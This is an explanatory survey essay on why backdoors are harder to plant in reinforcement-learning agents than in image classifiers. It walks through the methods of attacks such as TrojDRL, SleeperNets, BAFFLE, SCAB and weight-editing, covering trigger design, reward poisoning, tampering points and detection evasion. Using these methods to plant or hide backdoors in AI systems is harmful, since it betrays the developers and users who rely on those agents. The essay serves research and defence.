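# Why backdoors in reinforcement learning are harder than backdoors in supervised learning

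## What a backdoor is, in an image classifier and in a reinforcement-learning agent

A backdoor in a machine-learning model is hidden behaviour that an attacker plants during training. The model works as its owner expects until a particular signal, the trigger, appears in its input, and then it produces the output the attacker chose. Research on backdoors began with image classifiers, which are trained by supervised learning, meaning that they learn from examples labelled with the right answer. In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns without such labels. It acts in an environment, such as a video game, a driving simulator or a warehouse floor, and learns from numerical rewards which actions work well. In *TrojDRL*, Kiourti, Wardega and colleagues (2019) gave what they describe as the first demonstration that attackers can plant backdoors in such agents during training.

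Several later papers call the problem harder for agents than for classifiers. Judging that claim requires some knowledge of how backdoors work in classifiers and how many assumptions that case relies on.

### The classifier case

The standard example comes from *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017). Training a large network takes a lot of computing, so a user may outsource it to a company. The user sends the network's design and the training data, then tests the trained network on a validation set, a batch of labelled images that the user has kept back. If accuracy falls below an agreed level, the user rejects the network. A dishonest trainer therefore wants the network to pass this test but give wrong answers on images that contain the trigger.

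To plant a backdoor in an image classifier, the attacker copies some of the training images, stamps a small patch on each copy, changes the copy's label to the one the attacker wants, and trains the network on the mixture. Training pushes the network towards a rule that fits all the labels, which here means classifying the image as usual when there is no patch and outputting the attacker's label when there is one. One could build such a system from two networks, one that classifies the image and one that detects the patch, plus a final layer that selects between their outputs. Gu and colleagues found that a single ordinary network could do both tasks without any change to its design.

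They first tried the attack on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, where an honestly trained network was 99.5% accurate. They ran it once for each of the 90 ways to have one digit misread as another. Error on ordinary images rose by at most 0.17 percentage points, and error on patched images, counted against the attacker's labels, never exceeded 0.09%. They then tried US traffic signs, where three backdoored detectors labelled between 90% and 94% of the marked stop signs as speed-limit signs. Average accuracy on clean signs was between 87.1% and 90.2%, against 90.0% for the honest detector. These averages make the attack look slightly harder to detect than it was. In the worst of the three detectors, accuracy on genuine speed-limit signs fell from 88.3% to 76.3%, which a user who checked each class separately might have noticed.

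The effect does not depend on deep networks. Khan and Abusager (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, repeated the attack with three much simpler classifiers on MNIST and on Fashion-MNIST, a similar collection of clothing pictures. When they altered 5% to 20% of the training images, the classifiers gave the attacker's label to between 96.7% and 100% of test images with the trigger. Accuracy on clean digits changed by at most 1.15 percentage points, and accuracy on clean clothing pictures fell by at most 3.3 points. For comparison, they tested label flipping, which puts random wrong labels on unaltered images. Flipping 20% of the labels lowered one classifier's accuracy on the digits by 7 points, which an ordinary test would show.

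*Backdoor Learning* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2020), a survey of the field, defines the measures used in backdoor experiments. The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs to which the model gives the attacker's label. Benign accuracy is the model's accuracy on ordinary inputs. The poisoning rate is the share of training examples that the attacker has altered.

All of this rests on conditions that hold for almost any image classifier, and that the early papers had little reason to spell out:

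- The dataset is fixed. Training does not change which images it contains, so the attacker's alterations stay where the attacker put them.
- Every input has a correct label. A poisoned example usually carries a wrong one, and a wrong label is something that a checker can recognise.
- The examples are independent. Altering one image alters no other.
- The trigger is visible in a single input, so a detector can examine images one at a time.
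- Each input leads to one output with one consequence, and the attacker's success is a simple count of wrong labels.
- A person could look at the data. Li and colleagues point out that even when the patch itself is invisible, the poisoned images tend to look mislabelled, and an inspector who compares images with labels can find them. Attackers have had to work around this: *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks* (2019) studies attacks in which every poisoned image appears correctly labelled to a human.
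- The defender holds clean labelled examples. The user in BadNets has the validation set, and Li and colleagues describe a user who retrains a suspect model briefly on a small clean dataset to weaken any backdoor.

The last two are matters of practice more than of principle. A company that scrapes millions of images from the web will not look at all of them either, so part of any difference from reinforcement learning may come from the size of the dataset.

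### The reinforcement-learning loop

At each step, the agent observes the state of its environment, picks an action, receives a reward and moves to a new state. This kind of task is formally described as a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states S, a set of actions A, a reward function R, the environment dynamics T, and a discount factor γ (gamma). The environment dynamics determine which state follows a given state and action, usually as a probability for each possible next state. "Markov" means that these dynamics depend only on the current state and action, not on earlier ones.

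The agent's policy, written π, is the rule that gives a probability to each action in each state. In deep reinforcement learning a neural network computes those probabilities, and training adjusts the network so that the agent collects more reward over the task as a whole. *Beyond Training-time Poisoning* (2025), a paper on backdoors that attackers can insert at other points than the training data, gives the objective in its usual form. The agent maximises its expected return, where the return is the sum of future rewards, each later one shrunk by the discount factor:

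G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, with γ at least 0 and less than 1.

Suppose a warehouse robot is at a junction with three steps left and a discount factor of γ = 0.9. If it turns right, its rewards are 2, 0 and 10, so its return is 2 + 0.9 × 0 + 0.81 × 10 = 10.1. If it turns left, its rewards are 4, 0 and 0, so its return is 4. Turning right is the better choice, even though turning left gives a larger immediate reward.

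Working backwards gives the same figure. The return from the last step is 10, from the middle step 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9, and from the junction 2 + 0.9 × 9 = 10.1. Each return is the reward at that step plus γ times the return that follows, and many learning algorithms rely on this relation. This matters for attacks because changing one reward also changes the returns from earlier steps. If the final 10 became 0, the return from the junction would drop from 10.1 to 2, although nothing at the junction had changed.

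Both the dynamics and the policy can involve chance, so agents work with averages. The value of a state, V(s), is the expected return from it under a given policy. Suppose the robot's delivery point is blocked half the time, and the last reward is 0 when it is blocked. Turning right is then worth 2 + 0.81 × 5 = 6.05 on average. If the policy turns right four times out of five, the value of the junction is 0.8 × 6.05 + 0.2 × 4 = 5.64. The expected return after a particular first action is written Q(s, a), which here is 6.05 for right and 4 for left. An action's advantage is Q(s, a) minus V(s), which is +0.41 for right and −1.64 for left. Kiourti and colleagues attacked a common type of algorithm, the actor-critic, which raises the probability of actions with a high advantage.

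This loop has no equivalent of a label. *Adversarial Sequential Decision Making* (2022), a tutorial on attacks against agents, shows this by applying the classifier method to an agent, with states in place of images and the attacker's chosen actions in place of labels. The method works on an agent that learns by behaviour cloning, or copying recorded actions, because the recorded action is the label. Most reinforcement-learning agents instead learn to favour an action because of the return that followed it, so an attacker has to change what appears to follow the action.

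### What the attacker wants

Rathbun, Amato and Oprea (2024), in *SleeperNets*, write the attacker's aims as two optimisation problems. Let δ(s) be the triggered version of an ordinary state s, let a⁺ be the target action, and let π⁺ and π be the policies of the backdoored agent and of a clean one. With E for an average over states and over training outcomes, the aims are:

Attack success: maximise E[ π⁺(a⁺ | δ(s)) ]

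Attack stealth: minimise E[ | V(s; π⁺) − V(s; π) | ]

Attack success means a high probability of the target action in triggered states, whatever the action leads to. Attack stealth means that ordinary states keep the value they would have under a clean agent, with both values computed in the original, untampered task. The attacker doesn't set the agent's behavior directly in either kind of state, but replaces the real MDP with a tampered one, and the victim's own learning algorithm finds the policy that does best in it. The attacker therefore has to design an MDP whose best policy takes the target action in triggered states, whereas in BadNets the attacker gives an image the wrong label.

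Rathbun, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Beware Untrusted Simulators*, extend the definitions to continuous actions, such as a steering angle. An agent will almost never hit an exact angle, so success means a small average distance from the target action. They also require that no triggered state be an ordinary state of the task. *SleeperNets* makes the same assumption in its proofs, because otherwise the tampered and genuine rewards could favor different actions in the same state.

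The vocabulary of classifier research carries over to agents with some adjustment:

| In an image classifier | In a reinforcement-learning agent |
|---|---|
| Triggered image | Triggered state |
| Target label | Target action |
| Attack success rate: share of triggered images that get the target label | Attack success rate: how often the agent takes the target action when the trigger is present |
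| Benign accuracy: accuracy on ordinary images | Benign return: return without the trigger, compared with that of a clean agent |
| Poisoning rate: share of altered examples | Poisoning rate: share of altered training steps |

The attack success rate appears in both columns, but it is harder to interpret for agents. *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks* counts only test images whose true label differs from the target, so the attack gets no credit for images the model would have put in that class anyway. A state has no true action, so this exclusion isn't possible for agents. Kiourti and colleagues instead compare the rate with how often a clean agent takes the target action. A high rate means little if the target action is "accelerate" and clean agents accelerate most of the time.

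The way researchers take the measurement is a second complication. For *SleeperNets*, Rathbun and colleagues ran an ordinary episode, applied the trigger to every observation in it, and computed the probability of the target action at each one. This measures how reliably the trigger works in the states that a normal run passes through. It doesn't cover the states that the agent would reach after taking the target action several times in a row, or measure the harm that the attack does.

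Some definitions of a backdoor include the harm it does. *TrojanTO* (2025) separates action-level backdoors, which force a particular action, from policy-level backdoors, which aim at a long-term result such as a low return, through whatever actions produce it. *PolicyGuard* (Guo and Huang, 2026) uses a policy-level definition, in which the agent follows one policy to try to win and switches to another to try to lose when the trigger is present. Results under the two definitions are not interchangeable. An agent can take the target action every time and lose little return, because that action was often sensible anyway. It can also fail badly when the trigger appears by making nearly random moves, with no particular target action.

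### Neighbouring attacks

Backdoors can be confused with adversarial examples, which are inputs that an attacker has altered slightly so that a finished model gets them wrong. The attacker does not change the model itself. Gu and colleagues compare adversarial examples to bugs in a program and contrast them with backdoors, which someone inserts deliberately. *PNAct* (2025), a paper on agents that must respect safety limits, adds that adversarial changes generally have to be found by optimisation, because random or simple patterns have little effect on a model without a backdoor. A backdoored model responds to a simple pattern because it was trained to. When the target is a running agent, *SleeperNets* notes, an attacker who relies on adversarial examples often has to find a new alteration for each observation, which takes a lot of computation, while a backdoor's trigger stays the same.

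A backdoor attacker needs access both during training and at test time. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, notes in its taxonomy of machine-learning attacks that backdoors are the only attacks in the literature that need control of both training data and test data. The taxonomy itself has roots in supervised learning. Its list of six attacker capabilities includes control over labels but does not mention rewards or environment dynamics.

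The other related attack is poisoning that replaces the agent's whole policy. The attacker alters rewards or actions during training until the agent learns a policy of the attacker's choosing, which it then follows all the time. In *SleeperNets*, Rathbun and colleagues treat this as a separate threat because it involves no trigger and no change to what the agent observes. The tutorial *Adversarial Sequential Decision Making* treats a backdoor as a special case of policy replacement, in which the attacker's chosen policy matches the best policy in every state that normal operation reaches and does badly in the triggered states. Both descriptions are correct. The tutorial's description explains why methods for policy replacement can also plant backdoors. The distinction in *SleeperNets* matters more to a defender, because ordinary testing reveals a replaced policy but may miss a backdoored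 one.

Kiourti and colleagues also require that a clean agent perform about equally well with or without the trigger, which helps distinguish a backdoor from an ordinary weakness. If the trigger also makes clean agents perform worse, such agents are sensitive to it in general, and the tampering in training may have contributed nothing.

### Three meanings of "harder"

In papers that call backdoors in reinforcement learning harder than backdoors in classifiers, "harder" has at least three meanings. The backdoors may be harder to plant, which helps defenders, or they may be harder to detect or do damage that is harder to bound, either of which helps attackers.

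In a later version of the *TrojDRL* paper, Kiourti and colleagues call planting a backdoor in an agent "arguably more challenging" than planting one in a classifier, because the attack has to disrupt a run of decisions instead of changing only one. The agent must also keep performing well without the trigger, and they see the tension between these two objectives as central to the difficulty. Classifiers involve a similar tension. Gu and colleagues found that a larger share of patched images made the backdoor more reliable but reduced ordinary accuracy. The need to disrupt a run of decisions is specific to agents, but it depends on the attacker's goal, since an attacker may want only a single wrong action at a bad moment.

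*Adversarial Sequential Decision Making*, by contrast, says that planting a backdoor in an agent "may even be easier" than policy replacement, another training-time attack, because the attacker usually does not care how much tampering it takes. It does not compare agents with classifiers. Its premise is also open to dispute, since Rathbun and colleagues, in *Beware Untrusted Simulators*, treat a low poisoning rate as part of staying hidden. Published poisoning rates do not settle whether agents are harder to backdoor than classifiers. The *TrojDRL* attack altered 20,000 of 80 million training states, or 0.025%, while the lowest rate that Khan and Abusager tried was 5% of 8,000 images, or 400. The agent looks far easier to corrupt when measured by the share of data altered, even though the attack on it made fifty times as many alterations. Neither experiment looked for the minimum under conditions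 that match the other's.

Guo and Huang propose a method for detecting triggered steps while an agent is running, and they argue that this is harder than detecting triggers for a classifier. An image trigger is "stateless" because everything a detector needs is in the one image. A detector for agents has to reason about how states and actions depend on one another over time, and it has to decide before seeing the rest of the episode. They also mention that the defender often cannot see inside the model, but users of a commercial image classifier have the same problem. The argument about time is stronger for some triggers than for others. In one type of attack they describe, the trigger is a pattern in the agent's observation, much like the patch in BadNets, and a detector could in principle look for it one frame at a time. In the other type, the trigger arises from a rival agent's behaviour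 and may not appear in any single frame.

Backdoors in agents may also be hard to detect because defences built for classifiers may not apply to agents at all. Kiourti and colleagues observe that the defences available in 2019 assume a model that sorts inputs into classes, which is often a poor description of what an agent does. This does not show that agents are harder to defend in principle.

*BehaviorGuard* (Yu, Yin and colleagues, 2026), another paper that proposes a defence, calls backdoors in agents particularly dangerous because sequential decisions and complex dynamics can "amplify small behavior shifts into catastrophic outcomes". According to *TrojanTO*, this could happen if one forced action at a critical moment is irreversible, or if an attacker activates the trigger repeatedly to steer the agent over a longer period.

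Classifier errors can also have serious consequences. BadNets gives the example of a car that drives through an intersection because its sign detector misread a stop sign. But the classifier is tested only on the label it outputs, so the test doesn't cover what the car does next. For an agent, the consequences are part of the task, because each action helps determine the next state and therefore the next decision.

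All three statements appear in the introductions of papers about agents, where they serve as motivation, and each still needs testing. The claim about damage needs testing because an environment's dynamics can absorb a mistake as well as "amplify" it. In the warehouse example, a forced left turn at the junction lowers the robot's expected return by 2.05, from 6.05 to 4. If both corridors led to the same place and gave the same reward, the turn would not reduce the return at all. If the left-hand corridor ended in a stairwell, the robot could make every later decision correctly and still not recover the loss. A fair test would therefore measure the return lost per triggered step, both in environments where the agent can recover from errors and in environments where it can't.

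## Training data that the agent produces itself, and who can tamper with it

Unlike a classifier trained on a fixed dataset, an agent that learns by acting produces its own training data. Its current policy determines which states it visits and which actions it tries there, so the data change as the policy changes. This can make a backdoor harder to plant, because the attacker may run out of useful examples. But training an agent also involves more components than training a classifier on labelled images, and it is harder to protect because an attacker could tamper with any of them.

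### Running out of examples

Suppose an attacker wants the warehouse robot to turn left at the junction whenever the trigger is present. The attacker can change the robot's observations and rewards, but not which way it turns. Kiourti and colleagues call this a weak attacker and have in mind someone who supplies a tampered training environment. Such an attacker can reward a left turn in a triggered state only when the robot happens to make one.

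Turning left is the worse choice in the ordinary task, so training makes left turns rarer. They also become rarer at triggered junctions until the network learns to treat those junctions differently. Suppose the robot turns left half the time in the first round of training, the probability halves every round, and the attacker triggers 100 junction visits per round. The attacker can then expect to reward 50 left turns in round one, about 3 in round five and 0.1 in round ten. An attacker who gains access only after round ten can expect to reward about 0.1 left turns in all later rounds combined.

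Assuming a steady halving understates the influence of an attacker who starts early, since 50 rewarded left turns might reverse the trend. The attacker can also punish right turns. Kiourti and colleagues' attack gives a reward of +1 for the target action in a triggered state and −1 for any other action. But punishment has less effect as the target action becomes rare. In an actor-critic algorithm, the average push towards an action is roughly its probability times its advantage. Leaving later rewards aside, if the robot turns left half the time, the triggered junction has a value of 0 and a left turn has an advantage of +1, so the push is 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. If it turns left once in a thousand visits, the value is −0.998. A right turn then has an advantage of only −0.002, because the value already includes the penalty. A left turn has an advantage of 1.998 but almost never happens, so the average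 push towards it is about 0.002, or 250 times weaker than before.

An outsourced trainer, whom Kiourti and colleagues call the strong attacker, can get around this by overriding the agent's choices. Their strong attack forces the target action in half of the triggered steps and some other action in the rest. They planted working backdoors both with and without this power, but they did so in Atari games, where the agent has a limited set of actions and occasionally tries each one.

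The problem is much worse with continuous actions, because an agent almost never chooses a particular motor force by chance. In *UNIDOOR*, Ma, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested their attack with and without the step that writes the target action into the agent's stored experience. Without that step, the attack success rate fell from 89% to 42% on simulated robots and from 53% to about 10% in multi-agent games with continuous actions. On six simpler control tasks, most of which have only a few discrete actions, removing the step hardly changed the rate.

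When an attacker forces the agent to take the target action, the agent learns what that action leads to, which may be unfavourable. *Adversarial Inception Backdoor Attacks against Reinforcement Learning* (Rathbun, Oprea and Amato, 2025) gives an example in which the target action ends the episode immediately and another action leads to a reward of 1 on every later step. If the attacker has to keep rewards between 0 and 1, the target action can return at most 1, while the other action returns γ/(1 − γ), which is 9 when the discount factor γ is 0.9. The agent will correctly learn to prefer the other action, however often the attacker forces the target action.

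### Where an attacker can tamper

Following an agent's experience from the environment to the finished network gives seven places where an attacker could interfere:

| Point of tampering | What the attacker changes | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| Observations | What reaches the agent as the current state, usually to add the trigger | Control of the environment, the sensors or the link to the agent |
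| Actions | Which action the environment carries out | Control of the training run |
| Rewards | The number that the agent receives after acting | Control of the environment or the link to the agent |
| Stored experience | Records of past steps that the agent has yet to learn from | Write access to the agent's memory, or to a dataset that others use |
| Other agents | The moves of an opponent or partner | A policy that the user chooses to train against |
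| Software components | Library code that handles experience | A tampered package in the user's training code |
| Finished weights | The numbers in the trained network | A copy of the model and a way to pass it on |

An attacker who supplies the whole simulator can also change the environment dynamics. Attackers can tamper with a classifier's stored data, library code and weights too, but a classifier has no equivalent of an opponent whose behaviour during training affects what it learns.

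### Tampering during an episode and after it

Attacks on experience also differ in timing. In what Rathbun and colleagues call inner-loop tampering, the attacker intervenes while the agent acts. At each step, the attacker sees the state, decides whether to add the trigger, waits for the agent's action and then sets the reward. In outer-loop tampering, the attacker waits until the episode ends, reads the complete record of states, actions and rewards, and edits part of it before the agent learns from it.

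An outer-loop attacker can see what happened after each action before changing its reward. When the robot turns right at the junction, an inner-loop attacker has to set the reward without knowing whether the delivery point is blocked, but an outer-loop attacker can check the record of the episode. If the last reward was 10, the steps after the junction added 8.1 to the return, and if it was 0, they added nothing. A change of reward that is large enough in one case may be far too small, or conspicuously large, in the other. The SleeperNets attack uses the record to adjust the size of the change. An outer-loop attacker can also review the whole episode before choosing which steps to alter.

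Rathbun and colleagues argue that outer-loop tampering needs no more access than inner-loop tampering, because in both cases the attacker has broken into the machine that runs the training. This is true of an intruder, but not of someone who only supplies the environment and so cannot edit experience that the agent has already stored.

In outer-loop tampering, the attacker adds the trigger to the record after the agent has acted, so the agent chose its action in an ordinary state. If the robot no longer turns left at ordinary junctions, the record contains no left turns to reward. The inception attack of Rathbun, Oprea and Amato solves this problem by editing the action as well. The attacker finds a step where the agent did well, adds the trigger to the stored observation and replaces the stored action with the target action. In the warehouse, the robot turns right and gets a return of 10.1,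 and the edited record shows a trigger, a left turn and a return of 10.1. The robot never made the left turn, so the consequences of that turn didn't affect the return. With rewards kept inside the task's normal range, this attack reached a 100% success rate in several environments. However, the edited record contradicts what the robot did, so a separate log of its movements would expose the edit, provided that the attacker could not change the log too.

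### Recorded datasets

In offline reinforcement learning, the agent never acts during training. It learns from a fixed dataset of steps that somebody else recorded, which is useful when practice is slow or dangerous. This is the case closest to supervised learning, because the data don't depend on what the agent does during training. The attacker can write any action into them, even one that an agent would rarely try.

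Even so, *BAFFLE* (Gong, Yang and colleagues, 2022) found that copying the classifier attack was not enough. Adding the trigger to a recorded state and lowering the reward makes the agent less likely to repeat the recorded action, but doesn't teach it which bad action to take instead. Searching the data for low-reward actions doesn't work well either, because such datasets usually come from a reasonable policy, whose worst choices may not be very bad. *BAFFLE* therefore trained a second agent on the same data to get the lowest possible return. In a share of the records, it added the trigger, replaced the recorded action with the second agent's choice and attached a high reward. The attack requires access to the dataset, but not to the environment or the victim's training run.

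Researchers altered 10% of the data for three simulated robots and a simulated car, or 10,000 to 200,000 steps per task, and trained agents on the altered datasets with nine offline algorithms. Without the trigger, returns fell by 3.4% on average. When the trigger appeared for 20 steps in a row, average returns fell by 54% to 65% for the robots and 47% for the car. Spreading those 20 steps evenly through the episode reduced the robots' returns by only 13% to 28%.

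The backdoors were also hard to remove or detect. Gong and colleagues trained the agents further on clean data for a tenth of the original training time, but returns when the trigger was present improved by at most 8.1% on any of the four tasks. A defence from classifier research that tries to reconstruct the trigger from the trained model found one in only 2 of the 36 agents.

Gong and colleagues conclude that none of the nine algorithms is immune, but the trigger's effect varied widely. On the driving task, five of the nine poisoned agents had returns below 50 even without the trigger, compared with 440 for the best clean agent, so they already drove too badly for the trigger to make much difference. One of the better drivers, trained with implicit Q-learning, had its return fall from 420 to 379 when the trigger appeared, a loss of about 10%. Agents trained by behaviour cloning lost 60%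 on average. Behaviour cloning uses the recorded action as the label, so the attack is essentially the one in BadNets.

### Adjusting the attack as the agent learns

When the agent collects its own experience, the attacker has to deal with a policy that keeps changing. Ma and colleagues began by trying Kiourti and colleagues' fixed rewards on 38 combinations of task and backdoor, and no single value worked for all of them. A larger reward for the target action made the backdoor more reliable but hurt the agent's ordinary performance, and the right balance differed from task to task.

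UNIDOOR instead adjusts the reward during training. It starts only after the agent has begun to learn its ordinary task, then tracks both ordinary performance and attack success and raises or lowers the reward for the target action accordingly. Ma and colleagues tested it on 11 tasks with 53 backdoor designs. With one backdoor per agent, the average attack success rate was 85%, compared with 58% for the fixed reward, and ordinary performance was slightly better. With several backdoors in the same agent, the success rate fell to 68%, and in one multi-agent game it was only 5%. The comparison covers only the reward rule from each rival attack, because Ma and colleagues left out the other parts.

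This kind of attack requires sustained access. UNIDOOR has to read and rewrite the agent's stored experience during training, which gives the defender more chances to notice the attack than a single change to a dataset would.

The attack also works less well on an agent that has already been trained. On the six simpler control tasks, the average success rate for a single backdoor was 87% when the attack ran from the start of training and 75% when it began with a trained agent. On one of these tasks, which involves a two-legged walking robot, the rate dropped from 89% to 33%. Ma and colleagues attribute this to a loss of plasticity, meaning the network has become less able to learn new things.

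In reinforcement learning, the training data changes constantly, and a network trained on such data tends to lose plasticity, the ability to keep learning. Developers respond with plasticity interventions, such as capping the size of the weights or resetting inactive neurons. *Angel or Demon* (Ma, Lin and colleagues, 2026) examines how seven of these interventions, and five combinations of them, affect backdoors. Its 14,664 cases cover nine tasks and four attacks, including TrojDRL, SleeperNets and UNIDOOR.

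The interventions made little difference to attack success if the attacker was present during the original training. They mattered more when the attacker took a finished agent and trained it further. Most of them then weakened the backdoor. Capping the weights lowered attack success by 17% on average, but it also lowered ordinary performance by 20%.

The exception was sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), which steers a network towards weights that can change slightly without much effect on its errors. On three simulated robots, SAM raised the attack success rate from 18% to 33% and also improved ordinary performance. The most harmful combination, which included SAM, raised it to 42%, so the attack still failed more often than it succeeded. Ma and colleagues suggest that a backdoor usually depends on a small number of weights, which further training can easily disturb. Capping or resetting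 weights disturbs these weights more, while SAM moves the backdoor to a region where small changes don't damage it.

They also found that sharpness, the quantity that SAM reduces, varied over a range about seven times as wide in backdoored training as in normal training. A developer could monitor sharpness for signs of a backdoor, but it also differs greatly between tasks, and nobody yet knows what else makes it jump.

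### Opponents, components and finished models

Developers often train agents against downloaded policies. *Fox in the Henhouse* (Liu, Cullen and colleagues, 2025) shows that such a policy can plant a backdoor in the agent by playing within the game's rules. The paper's Supply-Chain Backdoor attack (SCAB) doesn't tamper with the victim's observations, rewards or code.

The malicious opponent normally plays to win, but occasionally it makes a short sequence of legal moves that serves as the trigger. If the victim happens to respond with the moves the attacker wants, the opponent starts losing on purpose. The victim then earns a higher return from the game's genuine rewards, and its learning algorithm links the improvement to those moves.

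SCAB relies heavily on exploration, because the victim has to produce the whole response by chance before the opponent can reward it. A victim that chose at random among five moves would produce a particular four-move sequence once in 625 attempts on average. Liu and colleagues tested the attack on three two-player Atari games, using two learning algorithms and two kinds of network, with a 3% probability that the opponent would start the trigger sequence. The trigger worked between 31% and 91% of the time, and the reliance on exploration may partly explain this wide range. Networks with a built-in memory were more vulnerable than those without one in every comparison, which makes sense because the reward arrives some time after the moves that earned it.

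According to the paper's abstract, SCAB achieves a peak success rate above 90% and reduces returns by 80% with "only 3% data corruption". The 3% is the probability of starting a trigger sequence, not the share of altered steps, so it can't be compared directly with the poisoning rates of other attacks. The success rate above 90% comes from one of the twelve combinations, the boxing game with a memory network. In that combination, the drop in returns depended on how much time the opponent spent on trigger moves. The victim's return fell by 84%, from 82.6 to 13.1, when the opponent spent 30% of its time on them, but by only 9% when it spent 5%.

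The attack was not always well hidden either. In Pong, victims without memory averaged 15.3 points when no trigger appeared if they had trained against the malicious opponent, compared with 18.9 for clean ones. A developer who knew what score to expect might have noticed. Further training against normal opponents weakened the backdoor only a little. In one test, 128,000 extra steps reduced the trigger's success rate from 83% to 70%.

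*Beyond Training-time Poisoning* moves the attack to the software and the finished model. Its first attack, TrojanentRL, hides in the rollout buffer, the component that holds recent experience until the agent learns from it. A developer who installs the tampered buffer plants the backdoor in every agent they train with it. Across six Atari games, the attack success rate was between 97% and 100% in three and between 23% and 31% in the other three, similar to TrojDRL's in the same tests. The paper says the backdoor survives full retraining. This is only because the tampered buffer plants it again, so retraining with a clean copy of the library should remove it.

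The second attack, InfrectroRL, edits the weights of a trained network so that the trigger activates a path to the target action. It requires no training data and takes minutes of computing. Its success rate was at least 99% in all six games, and the agents kept between 85% and 100% of their normal performance. The method adapts earlier work on editing the weights of classifiers. Exploration and reward don't interfere with it because the agent has already stopped learning, and its network only turns inputs into outputs, as a classifier's does.

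### How much access is realistic

Liu and colleagues object that most attacks on agents assume an attacker who can read and write the victim's observations, rewards or policy, access that "would obviate the need to attack". *Beyond Training-time Poisoning* likewise calls the usual requirements impractical outside academic research. The objection is fair when the attacker is an intruder, because somebody who can rewrite rewards inside a company's training system could probably steal, sabotage or replace the model with less effort.

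The complaint is weaker when the attacker is an outsourced trainer, who has all of this access as part of the job. It also leaves out one reason to plant a backdoor, which is that an intruder may lose access when training ends, but the trigger will still work after the agent is deployed.

Rathbun, Oprea and Amato point out that earlier attacks often rely on rewards that the task could never produce. In the Atari game Q*bert, where normal rewards lie between 0 and 1, TrojDRL and SleeperNets produced values as high as +6 and as low as −5. A simple range check would catch these values, and many training programs already clip rewards to a fixed range for other reasons.

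Claims that an attack needs little access also need checking for both training and deployment. BAFFLE needs access only to a dataset during training, but the trigger for its three robots is a change to the velocity readings, so the attacker would later need control of the robot's sensor data. For the car, the trigger is a small patch in the camera image, and Gong and colleagues suggest that a roadside sign could serve as the patch. TrojanentRL needs no break-in, but once the tampered buffer is running, it can alter observations and rewards from inside the training process, just as TrojDRL does. It needs less access only for getting the code in, and this has happened before. The paper cites, for example, a malicious package that replaced a genuine dependency of PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library.

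SCAB requires the least access at both stages, because the attacker only makes legal moves. Its practical weakness is that the malicious opponent has to track its own score and switch between playing to win and playing to lose, which Liu and colleagues acknowledge goes slightly beyond what an ordinary neural network can do. A user who downloaded only the weights would not receive the extra code this requires, and a user who read the code might become suspicious of the mode for losing.

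An attacker who can obtain a finished model and redistribute it under a plausible name has an easier route. InfrectroRL required no access to the training run and was more reliable than SCAB or TrojanentRL. The difficulty of planting a backdoor through an agent's own experience therefore protects only users who train the agent themselves or can verify that their downloaded copy is the one the developer released.

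## Delayed reward: why changing a reward is not like changing a label

An attacker with full access to a training run still has to make the target action look worthwhile to the victim, even if the victim tries that action often. With a classifier, the attacker can do the equivalent in one edit, by setting a poisoned image's label to the output they want. The training error on that image then depends only on whether the network gives that label.

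A label specifies the output a model should give, whereas a reward is only part of how an agent judges an action. The agent uses the expected return, which is the reward at that step plus γ times the value of the next state. The attacker can change the reward, but the value of the next state comes from the rest of the task and is often much larger. The changed reward therefore has to outweigh what the agent expects to gain later by acting differently. This makes a backdoor harder to plant, but it doesn't directly affect how hard the finished backdoor is to find or how much damage it does.

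Suppose the attacker gives a reward of c for the target action in a triggered state and −c for any other action. Let V₁ be the value of the state that the target action leads to, and V₂ the value of the state that the best alternative leads to. The agent will prefer the target action if

c + γV₁ > −c + γV₂, which is the same as 2c > γ(V₂ − V₁).

The right-hand side is the later loss, meaning the future reward the agent gives up by taking the target action. Training a classifier involves no such quantity.

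### A fixed reward

TrojDRL sets c to 1 and assumes that a task's rewards lie between −1 and 1, so the tampered rewards are the highest and lowest that an agent could normally receive. Without the penalty for other actions, the agent could learn to value a triggered state highly whatever it did there, and the target action would have no advantage.

The attack was tested on six Atari games: Breakout, Pong, Q*bert, Space Invaders, Seaquest and Crazy Climber. Altering 20,000 of 80 million training states, or 0.025%, was enough to make the backdoored agents take the target action in 99% to 100% of triggered states. Clean agents nearly always spread their choices over several actions in those states. In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball off a moving paddle, a clean agent survived an average of 723 consecutive triggered states before losing a life. The backdoored agents survived 24 if the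 attacker could force actions during training, and 26 if not. Without the trigger, they survived 660 and 621 states respectively, about as long as the clean agent's 613.

The inequality above implies that a reward of ±1 works only where the later loss is below 2. Two features of the experiment probably kept that loss small. In Breakout, about 20 states pass between hits of the ball, so the agent can usually undo a single wrong move. The attack also spread its triggers evenly through training, at about one in every 4,000 states, so the agent returned to normal play immediately after each one. The tampered reward therefore had to outweigh the loss from only one wrong move during training, whereas at test time the trigger stayed on and the wrong moves added up to a lost life.

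The same reward would fail with the warehouse robot. A right turn at the junction leads to later rewards worth 4.05 on average, after discounting and allowing for the chance of a blocked delivery point, and a left turn leads to none. With tampered rewards of +1 for left and −1 for right, a left turn returns 1 and a right turn returns −1 + 4.05 = 3.05, so the robot keeps turning right. To make the left turn worth more, the attacker would need rewards of +c and −c with c above 2.025. The required c also changes during training. Before the robot learns to reach the delivery point, its estimate of the later rewards from a right turn is low, so c = 1 might work at first and stop working as the robot improves.

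### Two tasks that defeat a fixed reward

In *SleeperNets*, Rathbun and colleagues use the term "static reward poisoning" for attacks that use a preset reward. They use two small MDPs to prove that this method fails in some tasks.

In one of them, which can be called the survival task, the agent chooses once between two actions. After the target action, it earns nothing more. The other action keeps it alive, and it earns c on every later step. If the starting state has the trigger, the target action gives a reward of c, while the other action gives −c immediately and then later rewards worth γc/(1 − γ). With c = 1 and γ = 0.9, staying alive is worth −1 + 9 = 8 and the target action is worth 1. The attack fails whenever γ is above 2/3. The threshold in the paper is 1/2, because the proof does not discount the first survival reward. Discount factors are usually close to 1 in practice, so the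 attack fails under either threshold.

An attacker might respond by raising c. The proof doesn't show that this would fail on a given task, because it fixes c first and then constructs a task with rewards of the same size. Suppose survival normally earns 1 per step, γ is 0.9 and 1% of states have the trigger. Setting the tampered reward c to 5 would then be enough to make the target action the better choice.

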